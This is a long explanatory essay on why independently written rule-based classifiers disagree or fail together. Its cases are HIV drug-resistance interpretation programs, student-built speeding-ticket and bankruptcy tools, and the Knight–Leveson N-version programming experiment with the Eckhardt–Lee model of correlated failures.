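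However, ANRS was strict on stavudine, returning "resistant" in at least 231 of the 273 sharp conflicts over that drug. The teams had judged each drug separately, so making ANRS stricter or more lenient overall would not have brought it into line with the others.

### One mutation behind 217 conflicts

Ravela and colleagues traced most of the sharp conflicts to particular mutations. They grouped viruses that had the same combination of results from the four programs for a given drug, and looked for sets of mutations that were common in each group. They then entered each set into the programs on its own, and if it reproduced the conflict, they had found a cause.

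A single mutation, T215Y/F, accounted for 217 of the 273 stavudine conflicts. It replaces the amino acid threonine (T) at position 215 of reverse transcriptase with tyrosine (Y) or phenylalanine (F). Given this mutation, ANRS returned "resistant", Rega "susceptible", and HIVdb and VGI "intermediate". The mutation alone was enough to rule out stavudine under the ANRS rules, but it affected Rega's result only when other mutations were also present.

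That one difference produced 16% of the sharp conflicts in the study. If the Rega team had changed its rating of T215Y/F to "intermediate", the overall rate of sharp conflicts would have fallen from 4.4% to 3.7%. The change would have made the programs look more consistent without adding any knowledge about stavudine.

Conflicts were rare for drugs to which a single mutation can cause resistance. M184V alone causes resistance to lamivudine, so once every team has a rule for it, they have little left to disagree about. The same is true of the non-nucleoside inhibitors, which also block reverse transcriptase. For the three in the study, kappa was between 0.91 and 0.95, and five positions in the enzyme accounted for 92% of the sharp conflicts.

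Resistance to abacavir and most protease inhibitors usually builds up through several mutations. Each team has to decide which mutations count, how many are enough, and whether some combinations cause more resistance than the sum of their separate effects. Ten mutations can occur in 1,024 combinations, and researchers have seen few patients with any particular combination. Where there is little evidence, experts have to extrapolate, and they do so in different ways.

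The causes of the conflicts fit this explanation. For the nucleoside inhibitors, which include lamivudine, stavudine and abacavir, 21 sets of mutations explained 91% of the sharp conflicts. One set (M41L, M184V and T215Y/F) produced 87 of the 184 conflicts over abacavir. For protease inhibitors, 28 sets explained only 74%, and about two thirds of the explained conflicts involved four or more mutations. Settling disagreements one mutation at a time would have been quick for non-nucleoside inhibitors but slow for protease inhibitors.

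### What an intermediate verdict hides

The programs differed greatly in how often they returned "intermediate". It made up 25.1% of verdicts from HIVdb, 18.4% from Rega, 12.6% from VGI and 4.0% from ANRS.

A program that returns "intermediate" can't be in sharp conflict with any other. The combinations of verdicts listed by Ravela and colleagues show that HIVdb returned "intermediate" in about 1,040 of the 1,356 sharp conflicts, or roughly three quarters, so those conflicts were between other programs. ANRS did not return "intermediate" in any of the listed combinations, so it was on one side of every conflict.

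A program that always returned "intermediate" would never be in sharp conflict with another program, but it would be useless to a doctor. The rate of sharp conflict should therefore be reported with each program's rate of intermediate verdicts. Similarly, for a gate that can refer an AI agent's action to a human, the rate of sharp conflict should be reported with the rate of referrals.

Tenofovir and lopinavir had kappas of 0.61 and 0.57, among the lowest in the study, but only 12 and 18 sharp conflicts, because most of the disagreements involved "intermediate". Counting only sharp conflicts therefore understates how much the rule sets disagreed about these drugs. Frequent use of "intermediate" doesn't fully explain why HIVdb and VGI had almost no sharp conflicts with each other. They also had the highest kappa of any pair, so the two rule sets really are similar.

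### Viral subtypes

HIV-1 has several subtypes, which differ genetically even in untreated patients. Subtype B is the most common in North America and Europe. Vergne, Snoeck and colleagues (2006) point out that the teams developed their programs on patients with subtype B, and that other subtypes naturally carry several mutations linked to resistance. A rule may therefore respond to a mutation that no drug selected for.

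*Discordances between Interpretation Algorithms for Genotypic Resistance to Protease and Reverse Transcriptase…* (Snoeck, Kantor and colleagues, 2006) tested later versions of the same four programs on a worldwide collection of viruses from other subtypes. The programs agreed on 93% of verdicts for non-nucleoside inhibitors, 84% for protease inhibitors and 76% for nucleoside inhibitors.

Some of the disagreements came from mutations characteristic of one subtype. In untreated patients with subtype C, the programs often disagreed about the protease inhibitor nelfinavir when the virus had changes at positions 36, 63 and 82 of protease. In untreated patients with subtype G, the cause was a similar set of changes that also included position 20. Snoeck and colleagues conclude that the advice a doctor receives depends on the patient's subtype, but that nobody yet knew whether response to treatment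 did too. So it was impossible to tell from the disagreement whether the programs that counted these mutations towards resistance were too strict or the others too lenient.

Low agreement can also come from a single rule. Zazzi, Hu and Prosperi (2018), in *The global burden of HIV-1 drug resistance in the past 20 years*, ran newer versions of ANRS, Rega and HIVdb on 33,057 viruses collected between 1996 and 2016. Overall agreement was 90% to 97%, but for protease inhibitors in subtypes other than B, agreement between ANRS and the other two programs was about 1%.

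The study attributes this to how ANRS interprets one drug, tipranavir. The study counted a virus as resistant to a whole class if a program returned "intermediate" or "resistant" for any drug in that class. A strict rule for tipranavir could make nearly all of these viruses count as resistant to protease inhibitors, even if the programs agreed on every other drug. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, so the 1% probably means that the programs agreed no more often than chance would predict, not that they disagreed on 99% of viruses.

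### Newer programs and newer drugs

Updates have not removed the disagreements. Gouissi Anguechia, Bouba and colleagues (2025, *HIV-1 cross-resistance to second-generation non-nucleoside reverse transcriptase inhibitors…*) studied 653 people in Cameroon who had taken older non-nucleoside inhibitors and whose treatment was failing. They compared recent versions of HIVdb and ANRS with HIV-GRADE, a German rule set, on three newer drugs of that class. The table gives the percentage of viruses that received each verdict.

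| Drug | Verdict | HIVdb | ANRS | HIV-GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etravirine | susceptible | 47.2 | 46.1 | 48.5 |
| | intermediate | 37.5 | 15.9 | 30.2 |
| | resistant | 15.3 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| Rilpivirine | susceptible | 32.2 | 36.1 | 45.0 |
| | intermediate | 25.6 | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| | resistant | 42.3 | 57.3 | 37.5 |
| Doravirine | susceptible | 33.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 |
| | intermediate | 40.9 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
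| | resistant | 26.0 | 45.2 | 30.8 |

ANRS still returns "intermediate" much less often than HIVdb. For etravirine, ANRS classified 248 viruses as resistant and HIVdb classified 100, so the two programs disagreed on at least 148 of the 653 patients. The kappa for agreement between them was 0.43.

Gouissi Anguechia and colleagues nonetheless describe the agreement as good. They rely mainly on Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two programs rank patients by resistance and was 0.68 for the same pair and drug. Two programs can rank patients almost identically and still use different cutoffs between "intermediate" and "resistant". A researcher who wants to know which patients have the most resistant viruses can use either program, but kappa is more relevant to a doctor reading one patient's report.

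The study names several mutations as probable causes. For etravirine it suggests L100I, which HIVdb classes as a major resistance mutation and ANRS as a sign of possible resistance. L100I can't be the main explanation, because only 38 people had it and it would make HIVdb the stricter program, when ANRS returned "resistant" far more often.

The mutations suggested as causes of the disagreement over doravirine, Y318F and F227L, occurred in only 2 and 28 people, too few to explain all of the 115 additional viruses that HIV-GRADE found susceptible compared with HIVdb. H221Y and F227L are more plausible causes for rilpivirine, because they occurred in 55 and 28 people and the gap between the same two programs was 84. Entering each mutation into the programs on its own, as Ravela's team did, would show whether it causes the disagreement.

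Such differences matter more for some treatment decisions than for others. Rilpivirine is given with the drug cabotegravir as a long-acting injection, which is suitable only for people whose virus is not resistant to either drug. *Emerging Trends in HIV-1 Sub-Subtype A6 in Belgium* (2026) found the mutation E138A in 6.6% of patients with A6. HIVdb returned "intermediate" for rilpivirine and ANRS returned "resistant", but either result counts against the injection, so the choice of program had little effect on how many people were eligible. In Cameroon the choice would have mattered more, because HIVdb classified 32% of viruses as susceptible to rilpivirine and HIV-GRADE classified 45% as susceptible.

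### Comparing the programs with laboratory tests

None of the comparisons so far shows which program was right. One way to find out is to test the virus directly. A laboratory measures how much of a drug is needed to suppress it, then divides that by the amount needed to suppress an ordinary virus. If the ratio exceeds a cut-off, the test result is "resistant".

Zazzi's team compared laboratory results for 6,053 combinations of virus and drug with the classifications from HIVdb, VGI and their own program, AntiRetroScan, which combines penalties with if-then rules. HIVdb's classification directly contradicted the laboratory result in 15.7% of cases, VGI's in 13.7% and AntiRetroScan's in 10.6%.

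HIVdb contradicted the laboratory test in 15.7% of cases, yet any two programs sharply conflicted with each other in fewer than 1%. In at least 14.7% of all cases, therefore, HIVdb contradicted the test and VGI either did the same or returned "intermediate". VGI failed to match the laboratory in 30.1% of all cases. If those failures had been independent of HIVdb's contradictions, the two would have coincided in only 0.157 × 0.301, or 4.7%, of cases. Comparing the programs with each other would have revealed very few of the cases in which they contradicted the laboratory.

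Zazzi, Romano and colleagues were not surprised that the programs agreed so well, because all three draw on the same kinds of published evidence. AntiRetroScan had even started as a version of HIVdb.

However, some of the apparent errors may come from the laboratory tests. Resistance is a matter of degree, and the manufacturers of the two tests in the study chose different cut-offs. For stavudine, the cut-off is 3 times the normal amount of drug in one test and 1.7 times in the other. When the researchers treated results within 20% of a cut-off as intermediate, HIVdb's contradiction rate fell from 15.7% to 12.7% and AntiRetroScan's from 10.6% to 8%.

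Three drugs, including stavudine, accounted for 40% to 45% of the contradictions. In nearly all of them, the programs returned "resistant" and the test "susceptible", and the virus had mutations from the group that includes T215Y/F. Laboratories struggle to measure resistance to these drugs, and some studies of patients suggest that the drugs work less well against such viruses even when the test result is below the cut-off. A laboratory test might therefore support Rega's result of "susceptible" for T215Y/F, while evidence from patients better supports the programs that returned "resistant" or "intermediate". Without the three drugs, the contradiction rates were 6.4% to 8.7%, still several times the rate of sharp conflict between programs.

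### Comparing the programs with patients' outcomes

Whether treatment works depends on all the drugs a patient takes together, so researchers add up a program's ratings for them. A susceptible drug usually counts as 1, an intermediate one as 0.5 and a resistant one as 0, with additional values for HIVdb's five levels. A total of 3 is roughly equivalent to three fully active drugs.

In *Comparison of HIV-1 Genotypic Resistance Test Interpretation Systems in Predicting Virological Outcomes*, Frentz, Boucher and colleagues (2010) calculated these totals for 3,763 treatment changes. The programs had predictive value. After 48 weeks, the virus was undetectable in 8% of cases where the ANRS total was below 1 and in 75% of those where it was 4 or more. The figures were 18% and 72% for HIVdb, and 12% and 72% for Rega, although the groups at both extremes were small.

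Frentz and colleagues compared the programs by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher total than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. At 48 weeks, the AUC was 0.67 for ANRS and 0.68 for both HIVdb and Rega. None of the differences was statistically significant at any stage.

Vercauteren, Beheydt and colleagues (2013) reached a similar result in *Clinical Evaluation of Rega 8*, with 9,231 patients from eight countries. They compared Rega version 8 with version 5, ANRS and HIVdb. Every AUC was between 0.59 and 0.63, with no significant differences.

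The programs made different mistakes. The next table shows the results at 48 weeks, counting a total of at least 3 as a prediction that treatment will succeed.

| Program | Successes correctly predicted | Failures correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Rega 5 | 67.4% | 54.3% |
| Rega 8 | 77.2% | 45.8% |
| ANRS | 74.8% | 46.6% |
| HIVdb | 64.9% | 55.6% |

The two percentages add up to between 120 and 123 for every program, compared with 100 for guessing. HIVdb recognised more of the failures and Rega 8 more of the successes, but neither was clearly better at telling them apart. HIVdb's extra levels may partly explain why it predicted failure more often, since a patient on three drugs scores below 3 if HIVdb finds even potential low-level resistance to one of them. The Rega team, by contrast, gave less weight to minor mutations in version 8 because it wanted to help doctors find a combination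 that would work.

So rule sets that disagree about individual patients can predict outcomes about equally well, but it may still matter which one is right in a disputed case. In the Californian data, two programs conflicted sharply on about 1% of verdicts. Even if one of them were right every time, this would raise its overall accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. The AUC figures in both outcome studies varied by 0.02 to 0.06 between subsets of the data, which is enough to hide a difference of that size. Vercauteren and colleagues acknowledge that their data may lack the power to show the benefit of small improvements to the rules.

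Many other things affect the outcome, such as whether patients take their pills. When Vercauteren's team added information about each patient's history and condition, the AUC for Rega 8 at 48 weeks rose from 0.62 to 0.68, a much larger gain than any switch between programs produced. Doctors had also used programs like these for about ten years to choose the treatments. They tended to avoid drugs that a program had ruled out, so the data contain little evidence of whether those drugs would have worked.

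A better test would compare outcomes with each program's classification only in patients on whom the programs disagree. In 2002, Schmidt and colleagues called for large trials that would randomly assign patients to different interpretation systems and keep everything else the same. Such a trial would avoid the bias from doctors' earlier choices, but it would need a great many patients, because the systems would classify most of them the same way.

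The four programs were never fully independent. Schmidt and colleagues noticed an overlap in their experts, and the team behind the comparison by Ravela and colleagues included researchers from Stanford, the Rega Institute, Visible Genetics and the Paris hospital laboratory that did much of the ANRS work. Ravela and colleagues urged developers to routinely compare their verdicts with those of other programs and to pay special attention to disputed mutations when updating their rules. That is sensible if it leads developers to new evidence, but two teams can also remove a disagreement by copying each other. Vercauteren and colleagues report that the changes in Rega 8 brought it closer to the other programs, but it did not predict outcomes significantly better than Rega 5.

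## Many programs for one speed limit

The makers of the HIV programs had to invent their own rules, often with little evidence about what a mutation does. A speed limit seems to leave less room for disagreement, because the legislature has already written the rule and a sensor can measure the speed. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether it does in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a 2013 conference paper also published as a chapter in *Robot Law*.

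Researchers gave 52 programmers the same record of an hour-long commute and the same speed limits. According to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, each programmer worked without collaborating and wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. These programs were hand-written rule-based classifiers. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students with a two-week deadline. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled the speed limits by hand.

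The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Others worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The researchers also explained the specification aloud to the third group.

For this one drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The range could not have been wider unless a program had ticketed the driver while he or she was within the limit. But two extreme programs could produce this range even if the other 50 all issued the same number of tickets, in which case 92% of pairs would have agreed. The range therefore doesn't show how much a typical pair disagreed.

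### Sixteen seconds of driving

An invented example shows how programs can reach such different counts without any mistakes in arithmetic. The limit is 30 mph, and a sensor records the following speeds, one per second:

29, 31, 32, 31, 30, 31, 29, 33, 36, 38, 37, 34, 36, 33, 30, 28

| The program issues a ticket for | Tickets |
|---|---|
| every reading above 30 mph | 11 |
| every unbroken stretch above 30 mph | 3 |
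| every reading above 35 mph | 4 |
| every unbroken stretch above 35 mph | 2 |
| every unbroken stretch above 30 mph that exceeds 35 mph at some point | 1 |
| every reading above 40 mph | 0 |

The three stretches above 30 mph are seconds 2 to 4, second 6, and seconds 8 to 14. A tolerance of 5 mph can lead to four, two or one tickets, depending on whether the program uses it to select readings, to mark where a stretch begins and ends, or only to decide which stretches get a ticket.

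The first five programs all classify the driver as deserving a ticket, so comparing their yes-or-no verdicts would show no disagreement, even though the driver could get one fine or 11 depending on the program.

The count also depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. If it recorded only the even-numbered seconds, there would be seven readings above the limit, all in one stretch, while the odd-numbered seconds alone would give four, in two stretches.

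### Where the law is silent

The readings show whether the car was above 30 mph at a given moment, but not what counts as one offence. An officer with a speed gun measures a passing car once or twice, so legislators had little reason to specify how many offences a driver commits by speeding for a whole minute. The programmers had to decide whether consecutive readings were one offence or many, and whether a longer offence was more serious. Of the seven sources of disagreement described earlier, the main ones here are what counts as one case and where to set the threshold.

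More detailed data makes the problem worse. If every reading above the limit is an offence, a sensor that takes readings twice as often doubles the fine for the same drive. At one reading per second, a driver who spent ten minutes above the limit would get 600 tickets. This seems a good reason to reject that rule, since whoever chose the sensor would in effect set the penalty.

Counting stretches also produces odd results. In the example, the driver gets two tickets for seconds 2 to 6 without exceeding 32 mph, but only one for the seven seconds in which the car reaches 38 mph. A programmer could merge stretches separated by a short gap, but would then have to choose the longest gap that counts as short.

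Programmers also had to choose a tolerance. Police officers usually allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket, according to Ars Technica, and some of the programs that followed the letter of the law issued far more tickets than an officer would have. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, describes cameras in Scottsdale, Arizona, that photographed only drivers more than 10 mph over the limit. No reading in the example would have triggered those cameras.

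Some tolerance is reasonable. In the experiment, hills pushed the car above the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, so a program with no tolerance would ticket a driver who was trying to obey the law. But the experiment can't show whether the right tolerance is 2 mph or 10.

Programmers also choose how much sensor error to allow for and how long speeding must last to count. A blog post, *proposed automated speed limit enforcement algorithm* (2014), recommends a 5% margin and a minimum distance, because even in the best conditions GPS locates a car only to within about 10 metres. With a 5% margin, the example still contains two periods of speeding: one second at 32 mph, which covers about 14 metres, and the seven-second stretch, which covers about 110. A minimum distance of 50 metres gives one ticket, and a minimum of 200 metres gives none. The post warns that a long minimum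 would leave streets with frequent traffic lights almost unenforced.

### What a specification changes

Shay and colleagues concluded that the bias in enforcement code "can vary widely" unless the authorities take precautions, such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. Practical Ethics gives only one range for all 52 programmers, so we can't tell how much the specification narrowed it. But a detailed specification would almost certainly reduce the spread if the programmers followed it.

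Suppose the specification requires one ticket for each stretch above 30 mph in which the car exceeds 35 mph at some point. Every program that follows it will issue one ticket in the example. If the author had written 40 instead of 35, every program would issue none. The programs would agree in both cases, but only because they all followed the author's choice. Their agreement would be evidence that the specification was clear, not that 35 was a better reading of the law than 40.

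A specification still moves the choice from dozens of programmers to one document that other people can read and challenge. It also means that if 51 programs issue one ticket and the other issues three, there must be an error somewhere, though even with a careful specification the 51 may be wrong.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the researchers' talk, describes their other recommendations. They wanted a committee or organisation to set standards for automated enforcement and the code to be open to inspection. They also warned against leaving the coding of laws to outside contractors, because details that seem minor can change the result, and someone with the authority to make rules should decide them.

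After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself. Even if all 52 programs had issued the same tickets, they might have enforced a rule that almost none of the programmers wanted to live under.

### Fifteen tools for one bankruptcy law

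A later experiment recorded in much more detail how people separately encode the same law. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy can cancel many debts, but the excerpt excludes debts from fraud, domestic support such as child support, and student loans. Student loans can still be cancelled if repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

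Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a tool that asked users about their debts and advised them whether the law applied. All 15 tools were rule-based, with fixed questions and explicit conditions on the answers.

Nobody disputes that, under the excerpt, courts consider each debt separately, so somebody who owes both child support and a student loan needs advice on both. Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice about all three kinds of debt. Several teams thought people could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their tools gave such users no questions about their other debts.

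Having a law student on the team did not noticeably help with this. Five of the six teams with a law student got the structure wrong, compared with eight of the nine without one. The groups are too small to show whether law students make a modest difference.

The meaning of "undue hardship" is less settled. Most federal appeals courts use a three-part test known as Brunner, and two use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. Two programs could therefore disagree about the same debtor and both be right, each in its own part of the country. The teams dealt with the phrase in five ways:

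| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Teams without a law student | Teams with a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left the user to decide what it means | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from another area of law | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored it and ruled out relief for all student loans | 1 | 0 |
| Used stricter versions of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Fifteen tools form 105 pairs, and in 26 of them, or 25%, both tools handled the phrase the same way. This rough rate overstates agreement, because tools in the same row can still give different advice. For example, of the five tools that used stricter versions of the courts' tests, three relied on Brunner alone and two combined it with the other test.

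No team with a law student chose the same treatment as a team without one. The teams with law students agreed with one another more often, in 67% of pairs compared with 44% for the other teams, partly because they had made the law harsher in the same way. The law students thought a computer needed clear categories, so they replaced vague terms with strict ones. Many of them turned a "minimal" standard of living into the federal poverty line, although many courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty.

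Two of the other teams made an even more specific mistake, and neither had copied the other. Both searched online for "undue hardship", found a definition in the Americans with Disabilities Act, and used it even though it concerned employers rather than debtors.

The study also shows how a specification can pass on an error. Five of the six teams with a law student put their design into an outline, flowchart or similar document, which the computer scientist then treated as the authority on how the tool should work. One flowchart stopped as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud, without asking about child support or student loans. If 15 programmers had followed that flowchart exactly, their tools would all have agreed and left out the same advice. In another team, the law student noticed that the tool skipped a question. The computer scientist replied that any problem must be in the outline,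 and the team changed nothing.

Unlike the students who wrote speeding programs, most of these computer scientists trusted their own work. Fifteen of the 19 were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students were. Escher and colleagues caution that companies with large budgets and long schedules may do better than students who had one afternoon. But every team finished early, so the mistakes did not come from lack of time.

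A meeting beforehand, like the one that brought the Australian copyright coders' terms closer together, can also spread one person's mistake to everyone.

### Checking a reading against outside records

If the author of a specification also grades the programs, a program can score well by sharing the author's misreading. Bae (2026) tries to avoid this problem in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. Bae wrote a program that decides whether a Korean company legally counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, then compared its verdicts with the status that listed companies had disclosed in 10,901 annual statements.

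The law changed in 2015, but a transitional clause let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. Lawyers can read the clause to mean that a company still too large after that date got another three years of grace, or that it lost its status immediately. Bae favoured the second reading.

The two readings led to different verdicts in 189 cases, less than 2% of the total. In those cases, the companies' statements supported Bae's reading 130 times, or 69%. Bae does not claim this settles the question, because companies can also misread the law and their statements do not bind a court.

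Bae also had four language models write programs from the text of the law. He used different methods to choose which provisions to give the models. For three of them, the method designed to find the right provisions had a larger advantage when Bae marked the programs against his own reading of the law than when he marked them against the companies' statements. The comparison was exploratory, and Bae notes that part of the gap follows from how he set it up. Still, it illustrates how marking programs against one person's reading can make them look better than they are.

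A similar check on the speeding programs would compare their tickets with those that officers issued on the same roads. Since officers usually overlook the first 5 to 10 mph over the limit, the strictest programs would score badly even if a court would uphold all their tickets.

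## Twenty-seven versions of one threat-detection program

The speeding programs disagreed partly because the law leaves gaps. In the mid-1980s, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, ran an experiment with a specification that left almost no gaps. The specification fixed the correct output for every input, so they could count each program's errors and test whether the errors of separately built programs were independent.

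### Why engineers multiplied failure rates

The experiment tested an assumption behind N-version programming, a method that Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write programs from the same specification without communicating. All the programs run on every input, and the system uses the output that most of them return. A system with only two programs can take a safe action when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs differed.

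A program that fails on an input once will normally fail on it every time. Littlewood and colleagues explain that failure is still a matter of chance because nobody knows which input will arrive next. A program's failure rate is the probability that it will fail on the next input.

If three programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, any two of them fail together on 1 input in a million, and all three on 1 in a billion. On this reasoning, some engineers argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Others wanted to test two programs by running them on huge numbers of inputs and treating every output on which they agreed as correct. Two earlier experiments had used this method, so if both programs had made the same mistake, the experimenters would have recorded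 a success.

### A million simulated radar inputs

Each program in Knight and Leveson's experiment was a hand-written rule-based classifier. It had to decide whether a set of radar reflections came from a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor missile. Its input was up to 100 points in a plane and many settings. The program checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results with "and" and "or" as specified in the input, and signaled a launch only if every relevant combination held.

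Twenty-seven students, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, each wrote one program. They were graduate students or advanced undergraduates and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass a test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson used a different set of inputs for each program so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program, which an earlier study had tested on several million cases. If a real system received one unusual radar event every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years.

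For each input, a program returned the launch decision and 240 intermediate results, all yes-or-no values. A program failed on an input if any of these 241 values was wrong or if it hit an error such as taking the square root of a negative number. The launch decision may therefore have been correct in some failures, and two programs could fail on the same input with different wrong values.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. The programs averaged 702 failures per million inputs. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

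Knight and Leveson then calculated how often two or more programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Call the failure rates p₁ to p₂₇. The chance that no program fails on an input is:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum, over all 27 programs, of each program's failure rate times the chance that the other 26 succeed. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the published failure rates, this is about 127 inputs in a million. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports the same figure.

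The actual number was 1,255. If the versions failed independently, the standard deviation would be about 11, and Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected one. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
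| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Comparing 1,255 with 127 understates the dependence, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or eight. Counting every pair of programs that failed on the same input gives 4,550 joint failures, about 36 times the 128 expected if the programs failed independently. The average pair failed together on 13 inputs in a million, compared with an expected 0.36.

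Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3, but program 20 failed on all 323 of the inputs that program 8 got wrong. Whether two programs came from the same university made little difference. Pairs from different universities failed together about 30 times as often as expected under independence, and pairs from the same university about 40 times as often.

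The dependence varied from pair to pair, however. Among the programs that failed at least once, there are 90 pairs with one program from Virginia and one from Irvine, and 54 of these pairs never failed together. Somebody who picked two programs at random could get a pair like 8 and 20 or a pair with no shared failures, and would need the correct outputs to tell which.

### Two mistakes that several programmers made

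Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them occurred in more than one program. They describe two of these shared faults in detail.

Four student programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference for angles from 0 to 180 degrees, because a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But they had to compare numbers with a supplied function of limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes near 0 degrees. The cosines of 0.02 and 0.05 degrees, for example, are both 1.00000 to five decimal places. The four programs gave wrong results in borderline cases like this. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

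The other mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0 degrees if the other two points lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie in opposite directions. More than one programmer forgot that the points are also in line at 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, because the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

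Neither mistake came from an ambiguous specification, which Knight and Leveson had already rewritten after an earlier team ran into ambiguities with it. One requirement was to compare angles and the other was to check whether three points were in line. Each has only one meaning, and someone who knew the mathematics could have written a correct program from it. Knight and Leveson blame the first mistake on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second on a poor understanding of geometry, so a clearer text would probably not have prevented either.

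Programs can also fail on the same inputs when their programmers make different mistakes. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found such failures caused by errors that looked unrelated. They conclude that some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Checking that no two programs contain the same bug is therefore not enough to establish independence.

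### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee had already derived the formula that explains why Team A's and Team B's message filters would share errors. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have taken on the task, and define the difficulty of an input, θ, as the share whose programs would fail on it.

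Now pick two programs at random from this population. On an input of difficulty θ, each fails with probability θ, and since the two choices are independent, both fail with probability θ². The joint failure rate is therefore the average of θ² over all the inputs that occur in use. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

joint failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

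Engineers who multiply failure rates to predict joint failures leave out the variance in difficulty. Suppose 10% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest never cause a failure. Each program fails on 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, of all inputs, so multiplication predicts that two programs will fail together on 0.0001. But they fail together on 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, of the hard inputs, which is 0.001 of all inputs and ten times the prediction. The difference of 0.0009 is the variance in difficulty. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other fails rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

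The joint failure rate depends on how concentrated the difficulty is, even if the average failure rate stays the same:

| Share of inputs that are hard | Difficulty of those inputs | One program fails | Both fail | Multiple of the independent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Eckhardt and Lee consider the equal difficulty in the first row unlikely in most applications. In one hypothetical population, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed the programs failed independently would expect a majority vote of five to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it would actually take 17.

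The formula describes the average over all the pairs that the population could produce. Two particular programs can still fail on entirely different inputs.

Difficulty can also come from the structure of the rules. In *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), Bishop describes an effect he calls error masking. Many rule sets flag an input if any one of several conditions holds. If a program wrongly evaluates one condition, the mistake does not change the output as long as another condition holds.

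Suppose the other conditions are all false on 10% of inputs, and each of two programs independently gets its remaining condition wrong on 1% of inputs. These mistakes affect the output only on that 10%, so each program's output is wrong on 0.1% of all inputs. Within the 10%, both programs are wrong on 1 input in 10,000, which is 1 in 100,000 of all inputs. That is ten times the 1 in a million predicted by multiplying the two programs' failure rates.

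The missile program contains many such "or" rules. Bishop suggests the program may be close to a worst case for this effect, so other programs may show less dependence than Knight and Leveson found. A content filter that blocks a message if any of its rules matches also has this "or" structure.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that an input is equally hard for both teams. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to teams that use different methods, so that each input has one difficulty for method A and another for method B. The formula becomes:

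joint failure rate = failure rate of A × failure rate of B + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method fails with probability 0.1 on its own hard 10% of inputs and never fails on the rest:

- If the same inputs are hard for both, the programs fail together on 0.1% of inputs, as before.
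- If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together on 0.05%.
- If a tenth are, the rate is 0.01%, exactly as independence predicts.
- If none are, the programs never fail together.

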